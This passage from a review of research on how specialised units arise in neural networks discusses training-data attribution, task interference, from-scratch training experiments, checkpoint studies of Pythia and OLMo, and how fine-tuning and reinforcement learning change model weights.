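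The main study for social reasoning is *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the research institute Ai2, because such a study requires knowing what the model was trained on, as Ai2 explains in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). They sorted documents into 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, and estimated each category's average influence on four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests common sense about social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and of science and technology.

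Three of the four benchmarks drew on similar categories, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 between their profiles. SocialIQA's profile had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with the others. It drew more on literature, writing about social life, and question-and-answer formats, while the others drew on documentation and academic writing. Even the profile for social science knowledge was closer to those of the science benchmarks than to SocialIQA's.

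One odd category, texts about literature in the format of customer support, has a large effect on this result. Its influence on SocialIQA was 16 standard deviations above the average category's, which accounts for 44% of the variance in SocialIQA's profile (16² / 576). Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks to roughly 0.35, assuming they are Pearson correlations, so SocialIQA would still stand out, but less.

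To test whether the influential documents mattered, the researchers used unlearning, further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents. For each topic, they made the model unlearn either the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark or 1,000 random documents, according to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's data page. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), the conference version of the study, reports that unlearning the influential documents lowered SocialIQA scores by a median of 1.6 points more than unlearning random ones. For the two knowledge benchmarks, the difference was about 0.2 points, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage. The method therefore identified documents that matter for social reasoning, but failed the same test for scientific reasoning.

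The study can't test whether code or mathematics in the data mix leads to reasoning units. The researchers left the code and mathematics collections out of their 576 categories because the classification was designed for web pages. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a later position paper by members of the same team, also cautions that adding more of the data that helped form an ability may have little effect, and that a model can recover abilities it has unlearned. Other researchers have had less success tracing behaviours to training data. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that none of several common methods beat random selection at finding the data behind most of the behaviours the researchers tried to remove.

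### From documents to components

These studies all measure answers or benchmark scores. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) get closer to the question of units by linking training data to particular components. They studied induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. The researchers estimated which training samples most influenced these heads in four small Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters), then repeated part of the training with some of those samples removed or duplicated.

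The samples that most influenced the formation of induction heads were often highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Removing the influential samples, which made up at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads' emergence. Duplicating them sped it up, and doing the same with random samples had little effect. The heads still ended up about equally strong, so the data affected when they formed much more than whether they formed. If reasoning units behave the same way, moderate differences in the data mix might not explain why some finished models have them and others don't. However, induction heads are useful for almost any text, so they may be less sensitive to the data mix than a unit for reasoning about beliefs would be.

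Two studies controlled the training mix directly. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09% of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with synthetic mathematics problems. The model became much better at such problems, including some that needed more steps than any it had seen in training. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on mixes of general mathematical web text and worked reasoning problems. Loss on GSM8K was lowest (1.608) when reasoning problems made up 20% of the mix, but it was almost as low (1.613) at 10%. Small amounts of the right data can thus make a large difference to an ability, so two models with similar overall proportions of code and mathematics could still differ in reasoning.

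None of these studies measures units specialised for reasoning or social cognition, and there appears to be no published comparison of such units across models with known data mixes. The tools for such a comparison exist. Han and colleagues found domain-specific neurons in six models, including OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is public. Chen and colleagues designed their method to work for single neurons as well as attention heads, and have used it to find influential samples for smaller OLMo 2 models, though without retraining them. A comparison made without retraining would only estimate influence, and stronger evidence would have to come from experiments that vary the data.

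## Training networks from scratch to test data and architecture

Comparing finished language models can't show why one has specialised units and another doesn't, because the models differ in too many ways at once. Ablation shows what a unit does in a finished model, but not why the unit formed. To find the cause, researchers have to train networks that are identical except for one factor and compare what develops. They also have to repeat each run with different random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Otherwise, a difference between two networks might be due to chance.

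Training large language models from scratch is very expensive, so researchers mostly use small networks and artificial tasks. These experiments can show that a factor can produce specialisation, but not that it explains the differences between models like Phi and Mistral.

### Saving energy or avoiding interference

Specialisation may help a brain save energy. Neural activity uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, according to Han and colleagues. The brain's physical layout may also matter. Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, note that theorists have explained specialised regions by limits on how cells connect and by the geometry of the cortical sheet. Neither explanation applies to standard transformers.

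Han and colleagues instead propose interference, which can occur when a model processes a text and when it learns. They illustrate interference during processing with the end of a detective novel, where predicting the next word may require making deductions about the suspects, guessing someone's motive and using physics to work out a bullet's path. If the same neurons carry all of this, the signals may get mixed up.

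Separate neurons should help most when a model needs several computations at once. Suppose a neuron's activity is a + b, where a is +1 if Anna thinks her ball is in the basket and −1 if she thinks it is in the box, and b is +1 if some number in the story is even and −1 if it is odd. When a text involves only one of these, the other is zero and the activity is unambiguous. When a text involves both, an activity of 0 could mean "basket and odd" or "box and even", and later layers receive the same value in both cases. Using one neuron for a and another for b would avoid the problem.

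Interference in learning is easiest to see with a single weight, w. Suppose the model's output is simply w, task A requires an output of +1, and task B requires −1. The losses are

L_A = (w − 1)² and L_B = (w + 1)²

and their gradients with respect to w are

g_A = 2(w − 1) and g_B = 2(w + 1)

At w = 0, both losses are 1, and the gradients are −2 for task A and +2 for task B. Training moves the weight against the gradient, so with a step size of 0.1, one step on task A changes w to 0.2. The loss on A falls to 0.64, but the loss on B rises to 1.44. A step on B then moves w to −0.04 and raises the loss on A to 1.08, slightly worse than at the start. If the model trains on both tasks at once, the gradients cancel at w = 0 and neither loss improves. With a separate weight for each task, both losses can fall to zero.

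The same thing happens in a network with many weights. For a small step of size η on task A,

change in L_B ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

where g_A · g_B multiplies the two tasks' gradients for each weight and adds up the results. If the gradients mostly have opposite signs, training on A makes B worse. If the tasks use different weights, the sum is zero and they don't affect each other. If the gradients mostly have the same sign, training on A also improves B, and sharing is an advantage. The interference account therefore predicts separation only where tasks conflict. Code and mathematics might share neurons because much of what helps with one helps with the other.

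But a model can avoid interference without using separate neurons. If one neuron carries a + b and another carries a − b, later layers can recover a by averaging the two and b by halving their difference. Both neurons then serve both tasks. So the account explains why a model must keep its computations distinguishable, but doesn't by itself explain why they would end up in different neurons.

One candidate is the activation function, a non-linear function that a network applies to each neuron separately. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative values with zero. In the example with Anna's ball, "box and even" gives the two mixed neurons values of 0 and −2, and "box and odd" gives them −2 and 0. After ReLU, both cases become 0 and 0, so the model can't tell them apart. Neurons that carry a and b separately would still distinguish all four cases. A transformer applies an activation function to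 its feed-forward neurons but not to the positions in a block's output, which are the units that localizers select. Specialised computations may therefore be less likely to line up with those units.

### Many small tasks in one recurrent network

Guangyu Robert Yang and others in Xiao-Jing Wang's group at New York University did one of the experiments behind this idea in 2019. They started from the intuition that a brain has multiple areas because it must specialise to do many tasks, as Yang explained in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019). They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves over time, on 20 tasks, most of them similar to tasks neuroscientists give to animals. Depending on the task, a network had to remember a direction, compare two signals, match categories or respond in the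 opposite direction from a stimulus. One input indicated which task to do, and the tasks came in random order.

The researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied across the conditions of each task, then grouped units with similar profiles into clusters. One network of 256 units had about 15 clusters. The researchers then disabled clusters to test what they did. In two of the tasks, the network had to use one signal and ignore another. Disabling one cluster ruined performance when the network had to use the first signal, but left the other tasks intact. Disabling a cluster that was equally active in both of these tasks harmed performance on all the decision tasks.

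The clusters therefore corresponded more to steps that several tasks shared, such as making a decision, than to whole tasks. Specialised units in a language model might also correspond to shared steps. For example, Tsvilodub and colleagues' theory of mind (ToM) units also mattered for tracking which object was in which box, a step that many kinds of problem require.

The researchers then trained 256 networks, covering every combination of four activation functions, two types of recurrent network, two ways of setting the initial weights, four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and four strengths of a penalty on activity. The activation function mattered most. More than 80% of networks whose activation function kept rising as the input grew had over five clusters, while about 80% of those whose function levelled off had only two, the fewest the clustering algorithm could return.

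The penalty on activity imitates a limit on energy use, so it should encourage clustering if the energy account is right. But it affected the number of clusters much less than the activation function did. This is one of the few direct tests of the energy account, and it gives the account little support, although a brain's energy limits may be far more severe than these penalties.

Yang and colleagues couldn't explain why the activation function mattered so much. The loss of negative values can't be the whole reason, because one of the functions that mostly gave two clusters also removes negative values. Current language models generally use functions that don't level off, so this factor probably doesn't explain why some of them lack reasoning or social units.

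Training order mattered too. When the networks learned tasks one after another, with a technique that protected connections important for earlier tasks, most units served both of the tasks that included a signal to ignore. The same happened when the researchers allowed only some of the connections to change. A network that can't freely reorganise itself seems to reuse the units it already has. Learning several tasks doesn't always produce separate neurons in brains either. Recordings from monkeys doing similar tasks showed mostly shared neurons. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same patterns of neural activity carried information in several of them.

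### Faces, objects and cars

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, tested whether computational demands could explain why the brain processes faces separately from objects. They trained convolutional networks, which detect patterns in an image by applying small filters across it, to recognise faces, to categorise objects, or to do both. Networks trained on only one task performed poorly on the other, so features that are good for telling objects apart are not very good for faces.

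The network trained on both tasks developed separate parts for each. Its early layers did general visual processing, and the separation grew in later layers. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the researchers had built nothing specific to faces into the network.

In a talk abstract, Dobs reports that the separation was weaker in networks trained both to categorise objects and to recognise food or cars, for which the human brain doesn't seem to have specialised regions. The interference account could explain this if the features that distinguish one car from another also help distinguish cars from other objects. Training on one task would then help the other, so training would do little to separate them.

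Selective neurons can appear without training. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights of an image network and still found neurons that responded selectively to faces. A random network computes many arbitrary combinations of its inputs, and some of these will happen to differ between faces and other images. An experiment on what causes specialisation should therefore compare each trained network with the same network before training. It should also test how the neurons affect behaviour, because the link between measures of face selectivity and behaviour remains unclear (Lado, 2025).

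These experiments suggest that whether a network uses separate units for two tasks depends on which tasks it learns together, in what order and with what activation function. However, recognising faces is very different from reasoning about beliefs, and neither experiment involved language.

### Learning an abstract rule from varied data

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers to predict tokens, a setup closer to language models. They wanted to know when a network learns a rule that applies to any token rather than facts about particular tokens.

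The main task uses two rules, ABA and ABB. The model reads one complete example and the first two tokens of another, then predicts the missing token. After "cup dog cup red sky", the answer is "red", because the example follows ABA. After "cup dog dog red sky", it is "sky". The tokens are arbitrary and change with every problem. Most of the models have the same design as GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and roughly 90 million parameters.

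Li and Webb first looked for the mechanism by swapping the outputs of individual attention heads between ABA and ABB problems. The paired problems had the same third token, so only the rule differed. Swapping the outputs of three heads in an early layer changed the model's answer. At the third token, these heads attended to the earlier token that matched it, and their outputs were similar for all problems with the same rule, whatever the tokens. Li and Webb call them symbol abstraction heads. Webb and other researchers had already found such heads in pretrained language models.

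To compare training conditions, Li and Webb measured how easily they could switch the rule inside the model. They averaged the activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA problems and over 1,000 ABB problems. Then they changed the activity on a new ABA problem, at every layer, to

new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average

and did the reverse for ABB problems. The flip rate is the share of problems for which the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires. A high flip rate means that the model represents the rule separately from the tokens and uses it to choose its answer.

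The researchers varied the diversity of the training data in four ways. Most measurements come from the point in training when a model first reached 95% accuracy.

| What varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training problems | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
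| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always had the same role (A or B) | 100% | about 0% | 0% | 98% |

The number of training problems is the least informative of these factors, because models trained on very few unsurprisingly memorised them and failed on new ones. The results for token roles are more informative. If some tokens only ever appear as A and others only as B, a model can solve every training problem by learning which is which. Models trained this way were nearly perfect on new problems of the same kind, but their flip rates fell as more tokens had fixed roles. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, models with 100 tokens and entirely fixed roles failed, while models trained with a much larger vocabulary still passed. Two models can therefore have the same test score but different mechanisms, which is a problem for anyone who compares specialisation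 only in models with similar benchmark scores.

The effect of the number of rules is harder to interpret. Models trained on two rules saw patterns of three tokens, while those trained on ten saw patterns of five, such as ABCBA. The experiment therefore can't show whether the additional rules or the longer examples raised the flip rate.

Models trained with a vocabulary of only 50 or 100 tokens first solved the task in some other way, but developed a high flip rate if training continued long after accuracy had levelled off. This may explain why two of the experiments appear to conflict. The vocabulary experiment found a flip rate of 5% with 100 tokens. The experiment on fixed roles found 98% when no roles were fixed, but it also seems to have used 100 tokens, which would make the two conditions the same. The two figures probably come from different points in training. Vocabulary size, at least,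 seems to affect when the mechanism forms more than whether it forms, much as Chen and colleagues found for induction heads.

A larger model doesn't necessarily develop a general mechanism earlier. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a model with about half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate, while the standard model, over 160 times as large, had 0%. The large model became accurate much sooner, but its flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the shortcut, so it had to learn the rule. This is only one comparison at one vocabulary size.

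### Removing parts of the transformer

Li and Webb also tested whether the mechanism needs the features that distinguish transformers from simpler networks. In attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares one token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes in the values of those that match. Li and Webb trained these networks on data with 10,000 different tokens:

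- A standard transformer had a flip rate of 100%.
- A transformer with different feed-forward weights for each position in the sequence also reached 100%.
- A transformer that used the same vector as query, key and value reached 100% too.
- A transformer that compared queries and keys with a small neural network, instead of multiplying them, averaged about 90% and varied more between runs.
- A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and takes in all the tokens at once, reached 100% in all five runs.

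The perceptron took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, and the transformer took about 20,000. The perceptron's flip rate also fell as more tokens had fixed roles. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause of the mechanism.

There is good evidence that attention isn't necessary for this task, but weaker evidence that architecture generally matters less than data. Li and Webb compared the modified transformers with the standard one only at a vocabulary size large enough for the standard one to score 100%. Any advantage of the standard design would be most visible with less diverse data, perhaps a vocabulary of 100 to 500 tokens. The inputs were also only five tokens long, which suits a perceptron. A perceptron has no separate activity for each token, so Li and Webb had to change its whole internal state, which makes the flip rate a less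 specific test than in a transformer.

Li and Webb found a similar pattern in a task closer to social reasoning. The model reads two pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", followed by one of the names, and has to give the matching attribute. They tested whether changing an internal label for the first or second pair would make the model answer with the other person's attribute. The answer switched 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% of the time with larger ones. The rate fell from 100% to 44% when every token had a fixed role. Both transformers and perceptrons could reach 100%. A false-belief story requires the same kind of matching between people, objects and places, but the model must also keep a character's belief separate from the facts, which this task doesn't test.

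None of these results measures functional specialisation. Each network learned only one kind of task, so it had no other task to keep separate. A network could have a flip rate of 100% even if the rule were spread over all its neurons. Li and Webb's small transformers also reproduced only part of the mechanism found in pretrained models. Pretrained models use additional kinds of attention head to apply the rule to new tokens, while the small transformers gradually transformed the activity at the last position until it represented the right answer.

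### Data with and without a hierarchy

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) varied the structure of the training data. Natural text is hierarchical, in that the subject of a document influences the subject of each paragraph, which in turn influences the words. The researchers asked whether this accounts for three features of language models:

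- Induction heads continue repeated patterns.
- Function vectors are patterns of activity that summarise what the preceding text implies about the task. Adding one to the model's activity on another text makes the right answer for that task more likely.
- The Hydra effect occurs when researchers disable one component and later components compensate.

In their first experiment, each sequence had 16 segments of eight tokens. A hidden variable for the sequence, like the subject of a document, had four possible values and influenced a second hidden variable in each segment, like the subject of a paragraph. Six tokens in each segment depended only on the segment's variable, and the last depended on both variables. To predict that last token well, a model had to infer the sequence's variable from earlier segments. For the comparison data, the researchers kept the segments and surface statistics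 but removed the sequence's variable.

The researchers trained ten pairs of small transformers, and the two models in each pair shared a random seed. All three features appeared in the models trained on the hierarchical data and were nearly absent in those trained without it (p < 0.001). The average difference within a pair was 1.8 to 4.5 times the standard deviation of those differences, which is a very large effect. The Hydra effect was clear only when they disabled single attention heads. When they disabled whole layers, the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

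In a second experiment, they trained two 17-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial text. One text came from a grammar that divided documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences, with different common words in each document. In the other, each token depended only on a fixed number of tokens before it. The model trained on the grammar's text developed induction heads after about 6,000 training steps, and the effect of its function vectors grew at around the same time. It also showed a stronger Hydra effect than OLMo-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The other model did not develop induction heads, function vectors or the Hydra effect.

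Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is necessary for all three features, but their comparisons don't isolate its effect. Removing the hierarchy also removed any benefit of looking far back in the text. Induction heads and function vectors both use earlier text, so training wouldn't favour them if that text didn't help prediction. A better control would have no hierarchy but repeat phrases over long distances.

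The paper also offers a mathematical argument about specialisation. If different parts of a text provide independent evidence about a hidden variable, and the gradients from each part barely overlap (g_A · g_B is close to zero in the interference formula), learning from one part hardly disturbs what the model has learned from another. This should favour separate circuits for each part. But the argument assumes low interference from the start, whereas in Han and colleagues' account, conflict between tasks pushes them into different neurons.

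The test of this assumption is weak. The assumption requires every pair of gradients to have little overlap, but the researchers tracked only the least similar pair among 48 attention heads. Those heads form 1,128 pairs, so at least one is likely to have little overlap even if most overlap a great deal. Models trained without the hierarchy met the condition about equally well but didn't show the Hydra effect. The experiment therefore supports the link between data and the three features much better than it supports the explanation of specialisation.

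The Hydra effect could distort comparisons between models, because ablation can miss a unit when other components compensate for its loss. If some training data lead to more of these spare components than others, the resulting models could appear to differ in specialisation even if they do not.

### Whether artificial tasks can explain differences between language models

Li and Webb's results don't directly explain why some language models seem to lack reasoning or social units. In their experiments, 500 different tokens were enough for a flip rate near 100%. Language models have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and train on trillions of tokens of text, so if total diversity were what mattered, all of them should have developed the mechanism.

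Models could still differ in how diverse their training data is within a domain. One model might see a billion tokens of mathematics made from a few templates and learn shortcuts, while another might see a billion tokens drawn from many kinds of problem and learn general procedures. Likewise, fewer but more varied stories might improve reasoning about beliefs more than many stories about a small set of familiar situations. Li and Webb didn't test this idea, but it is a plausible extension of their findings. If it holds, the proportions of code, mathematics and fiction in the training data would not be enough to predict which units a model develops.

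The experiments that varied mathematics or reasoning problems in pretraining used more realistic data, but they measured only performance. Rohweder and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, which trained models on formal languages before natural language and found that hierarchical formal languages improved the models' grasp of natural language. Better performance alone can't show whether a model formed specialised units, because it could come from neurons that serve every task.

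A direct test would train the same model on several data mixes that differ in only one respect, such as the share of fiction, using the same total amount of text and several random seeds for each mix. Researchers could then use attribution patching to find the neurons for social and formal tasks. For each domain, they would calculate the within/cross ratio, which is the neuron overlap between tasks in that domain divided by their overlap with tasks in other domains. If fiction leads to social neurons, the ratio for social tasks should rise with the share of fiction, while the ratio for formal tasks should change much less.

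The models would also have to be about equally good at the tasks, since a model trained without fiction might fail the social ones. The researchers could compare the models at points in training when they reach the same accuracy, using only problems that all of them solve. Even then, equal accuracy can hide a shortcut, as Li and Webb's models with fixed token roles suggest. The test would need problems on which the shortcut fails, such as stories that have nearly the same wording but differ in whether a character's belief is true.

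## Following specialisation through pretraining and fine-tuning

Researchers can also study when specialisation appears by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved during training. Checkpoints are publicly available for some models, including Pythia and OLMo. Knowing when a mechanism formed doesn't prove what caused it, but can narrow down the possible causes. The data mix is a likely cause if reasoning units form during pretraining, while instruction tuning or reinforcement learning is more likely if they form later.

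### Overlap before any learning

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a Pythia model with 410 million parameters from scratch and used attribution patching at every early training step. They took their 14 tasks from the set that Han and colleagues had assembled. Eight tested language, two tested theory of mind (ToM) and four tested physics, but none tested formal reasoning.

For each task, they selected the 983 neurons (1% of the model's 98,304 feed-forward neurons) that most favoured the correct answer. They measured overlap as the share of one task's neurons that were also in the other task's set. Two random sets would overlap by about 1%.

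The leading pair of tasks both tested whether a word like "this" or "these" agrees with the noun after it, one using regular nouns such as "book" and the other irregular ones such as "child". Before the first training step, when the model's weights were random, the two tasks already shared 15.3% of their neurons, about 3.6 times Li and Li's expected baseline of 4.2%.

Their baseline is an odd choice. It is the average overlap, after one training step, between each of these tasks and a third version with an adjective before the noun, as in "this red book". Before training, those pairs shared only 2.8% to 2.9%, so comparing all the pairs at that point would give a ratio of about 5.4. However, another calculation also gives a baseline of about 4%. Early in training, both leading tasks drew roughly 40% of their neurons from the first of the model's 24 blocks. Two sets that did this but were otherwise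 random would overlap by

(393² / 4,096 + 590² / 94,208) / 983 ≈ 4.2%

An untrained model has learned no grammar, so the remaining overlap must come from the test items and the model's architecture. Li and Li don't identify the mechanism, but Pythia's design probably explains much of it. In a Pythia block, the feed-forward part doesn't use the attention part's output, so the neurons in the first block respond only to the current token. Li and Li measured attribution at the last token before the answer. In both leading tasks, that token is a word like "this" or "these", which differs between the two versions of each problem. The same first-block neurons will therefore change their activity in both tasks, whatever the model has learned.

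In the adjective task, the last token is the adjective, which is the same in both versions. First-block neurons therefore can't differ between the versions, and Li and Li found that their attribution was exactly zero. This explanation fits less well with the finding that the first block kept its neurons when the researchers inserted a random word or a punctuation mark before the noun. That would make sense only if the inserted item differed between the two versions of a problem.

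Neuron overlap in a trained model should be compared with overlap on the same tasks in an untrained baseline, a model with the same architecture but random weights. This matters for the 46-task results, which include these same agreement tasks. Han and colleagues controlled for similar prompts, but an untrained copy would also capture the effects of architecture and answer words. In tests with artificial prompts, Li and Li found that changing the answer word replaced about 85% of a task's neurons.

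Ablation results are less exposed to this problem. An untrained model answers at about chance level, so it has almost no accuracy to lose.

### The first steps of training

The overlap between the two leading tasks stayed at 13% to 16% for the first 17 steps. It jumped by 6.7 percentage points at step 19 and by 15.4 points at step 80, and was between 53% and 61% after that. A second training run had two similar jumps, at steps 23 to 25 and at step 75. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens, so the jumps came after roughly 40 to 50 million and 160 to 170 million tokens.

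Li and Li describe the jumps as the point where the division between tasks "locks in". That seems too strong, because later in the first of these runs the overlap fell by 15 points and rose by the same amount within about two steps, a swing as large as the second jump. Also, only about 10% to 22% of the neurons in a task's set at step 85 had been in its set at step 1. Training therefore increased an overlap that already existed, but mostly with different neurons.

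The lasting changes were in language, the only domain in which the model was clearly learning. The researchers estimated how much each training step reduced the loss on each task, and these reductions grew steadily for language but stayed near zero for physics and ToM. Physics tasks overlapped with each other about as much as with other tasks (a within/cross ratio of about 1.02), except at steps 19 to 23, when two physics tasks shared 40% to 50% of their neurons and the ratio reached 1.65. This increase began at the same time as the first language jump, so something affecting the whole model may have contributed to both.

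Li and Li conclude that modularity can't originate from a need to avoid interference, because the division exists before learning. But an untrained model has no useful computations to keep apart. The initial overlap shows that attribution patching can find a pattern without such computations. It doesn't settle whether interference shapes the neurons that come into use later in training. Evidence from the two runs is mixed. In one, the gradients of the language tasks came into conflict as their shared set grew, then agreed again after it shrank, but in the other the conflict was much weaker.

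The study's main analysis ends after 85 training steps, or about 180 million tokens, a small fraction of the about 300 billion used to train the released Pythia models. The study uses two runs of one small model, and its main findings are based on a single grammatical construction. The model hadn't learned the physics tasks, so its lack of physics neurons is weak evidence about how they would form.

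Li and Li also suggest that physics neurons are absent from Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters but present at 2.8 billion. They report this evidence secondhand and have only planned their own experiment with the larger model. All ten models in the reasoning and ToM tests had at least 3 billion parameters, so even if the threshold is real, it can't explain the differences in the first localizer experiment unless reasoning and social units need larger models than physics neurons do.

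### Language settles early

Released checkpoints cover the rest of pretraining. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 checkpoints each. At each checkpoint, the study used the language localizer to choose units, then tested how well those units' activity predicted activity in the human language network when people read or heard the same text. The paper calls this brain alignment.

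Alignment stayed at its untrained level for about the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and peaked at around 8 billion. It changed little for the remaining 97% of training. The timing was similar in models of very different sizes.

Scores on the grammar benchmarks BLiMP and SyntaxGym rose and levelled off at roughly the same time as alignment. Scores kept improving on six other benchmarks, which test abilities such as scientific, physical and social reasoning. Alignment was significantly more closely related to the grammar scores.

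This timing may explain why every model in the first localizer experiment had language units but only some had reasoning or social units. If language units form within a few billion tokens, every finished model is well past that point. Reasoning units might form so late that some models finish training without them.

The amount of training can't be the whole explanation. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which Meta reports pretraining on 2 trillion tokens, appeared to have both reasoning and social units. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to have neither, although Alibaba reports using up to 18 trillion tokens for that family.

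Brain alignment also doesn't measure specialisation. Untrained models reached about half the alignment of trained ones, even on entirely new topics. Combining information from several tokens was enough to produce some alignment. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't compare models with the human multiple demand (MD) or ToM networks, and they leave open whether particular units specialise in grammar or in reasoning.

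*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a similar point in training for language, using a different measure. It tracked how much better a model's activity predicts activity in one side of the human brain than in the other. This difference emerged between 5 and 13 billion tokens, just as the model began to write well-formed sentences. Scores for mathematics, world knowledge and common sense showed no matching change.

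Models begin to learn word forms even earlier. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to correct and incorrect sentence endings, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". Pythia models had begun to favour correct forms by about 100 million tokens of training and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. Li and Li's jumps fall on either side of the 100-million-token mark, which fits the idea that the jumps reflect early grammar learning.

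Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also conclude that meaning settles much later than word forms. They compared a word's internal representation at each checkpoint with its representation at the end of training. The similarity levelled off after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and about 2 trillion in OLMo 3. However, this measure always reaches its maximum at the final checkpoint, whenever training stops. Both figures are about a third of the way through training (100 billion of 300 billion tokens, and 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion), so they may depend more on the length of training than on when a model learns what words mean.

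### An object-tracking circuit before and after tuning

Later training could create new components, make existing ones more influential, or teach a model to use an ability it already had. The earlier studies mostly suggest that it works with what the model already has. *How does fine-tuning affect your model?* examined models on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely changed their underlying capabilities.

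*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies entity tracking in a real language model. Tsvilodub and colleagues' ToM units also mattered for this task, which involves objects in boxes.

The researchers first traced the circuit for this task in Llama-7B, a base model. The circuit consists of four groups of attention heads. Some find the position of the right object in the text, and others use that position to retrieve the object. The researchers then tested the same heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations with users, while Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic. In the table, faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

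| Model | Further training | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, training a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without this restriction | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits scored at most 1%, so the base model's heads clearly remained important in all three tuned models, and they kept the same roles. But Goat gained 16 points on the task, and the original circuit alone accounts for only seven of them. Goat and FLoat also used additional components.

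To find out what had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and Goat on the same problem and copied the outputs of chosen heads from Goat into Llama. Replacing only the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. The same worked with FLoat. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from heads that already retrieved the object in the base model.

These results are good evidence that tuning can strengthen an existing mechanism. They also show that training on arithmetic can improve a mechanism for tracking objects in stories, so training in one domain doesn't necessarily produce units that serve only that domain. But the study covers one task and one family of 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, none of which went through the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve reasoning.

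### How many parameters reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of parameters were unchanged, even though this training can greatly improve mathematical reasoning. Only 6% to 15% were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers and includes instruction tuning.

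Later studies show that much of this result comes from rounding, so it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning adjusts only a small reasoning module.

The models store their parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. A typical reinforcement learning step moves a parameter by about 0.000003, so a parameter that starts at an exact bfloat16 value would need about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which the small changes add up, but published models normally contain only the rounded values.

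Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0000076 apart, so a change in the stored number could go uncounted. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, corrected for this by testing whether the stored values were identical. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, looked at single training steps, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) includes measurements of the 32-bit copy.

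| Source | What it compares | Unchanged, reinforcement learning | Unchanged, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | models before and after training, with a fixed tolerance | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | models before and after training, exact stored values | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | one step, 16-bit values | about 99% | – |
| *SparseRL-Sync* | one update in a 30-billion-parameter model, 32-bit values | 0.54% | – |

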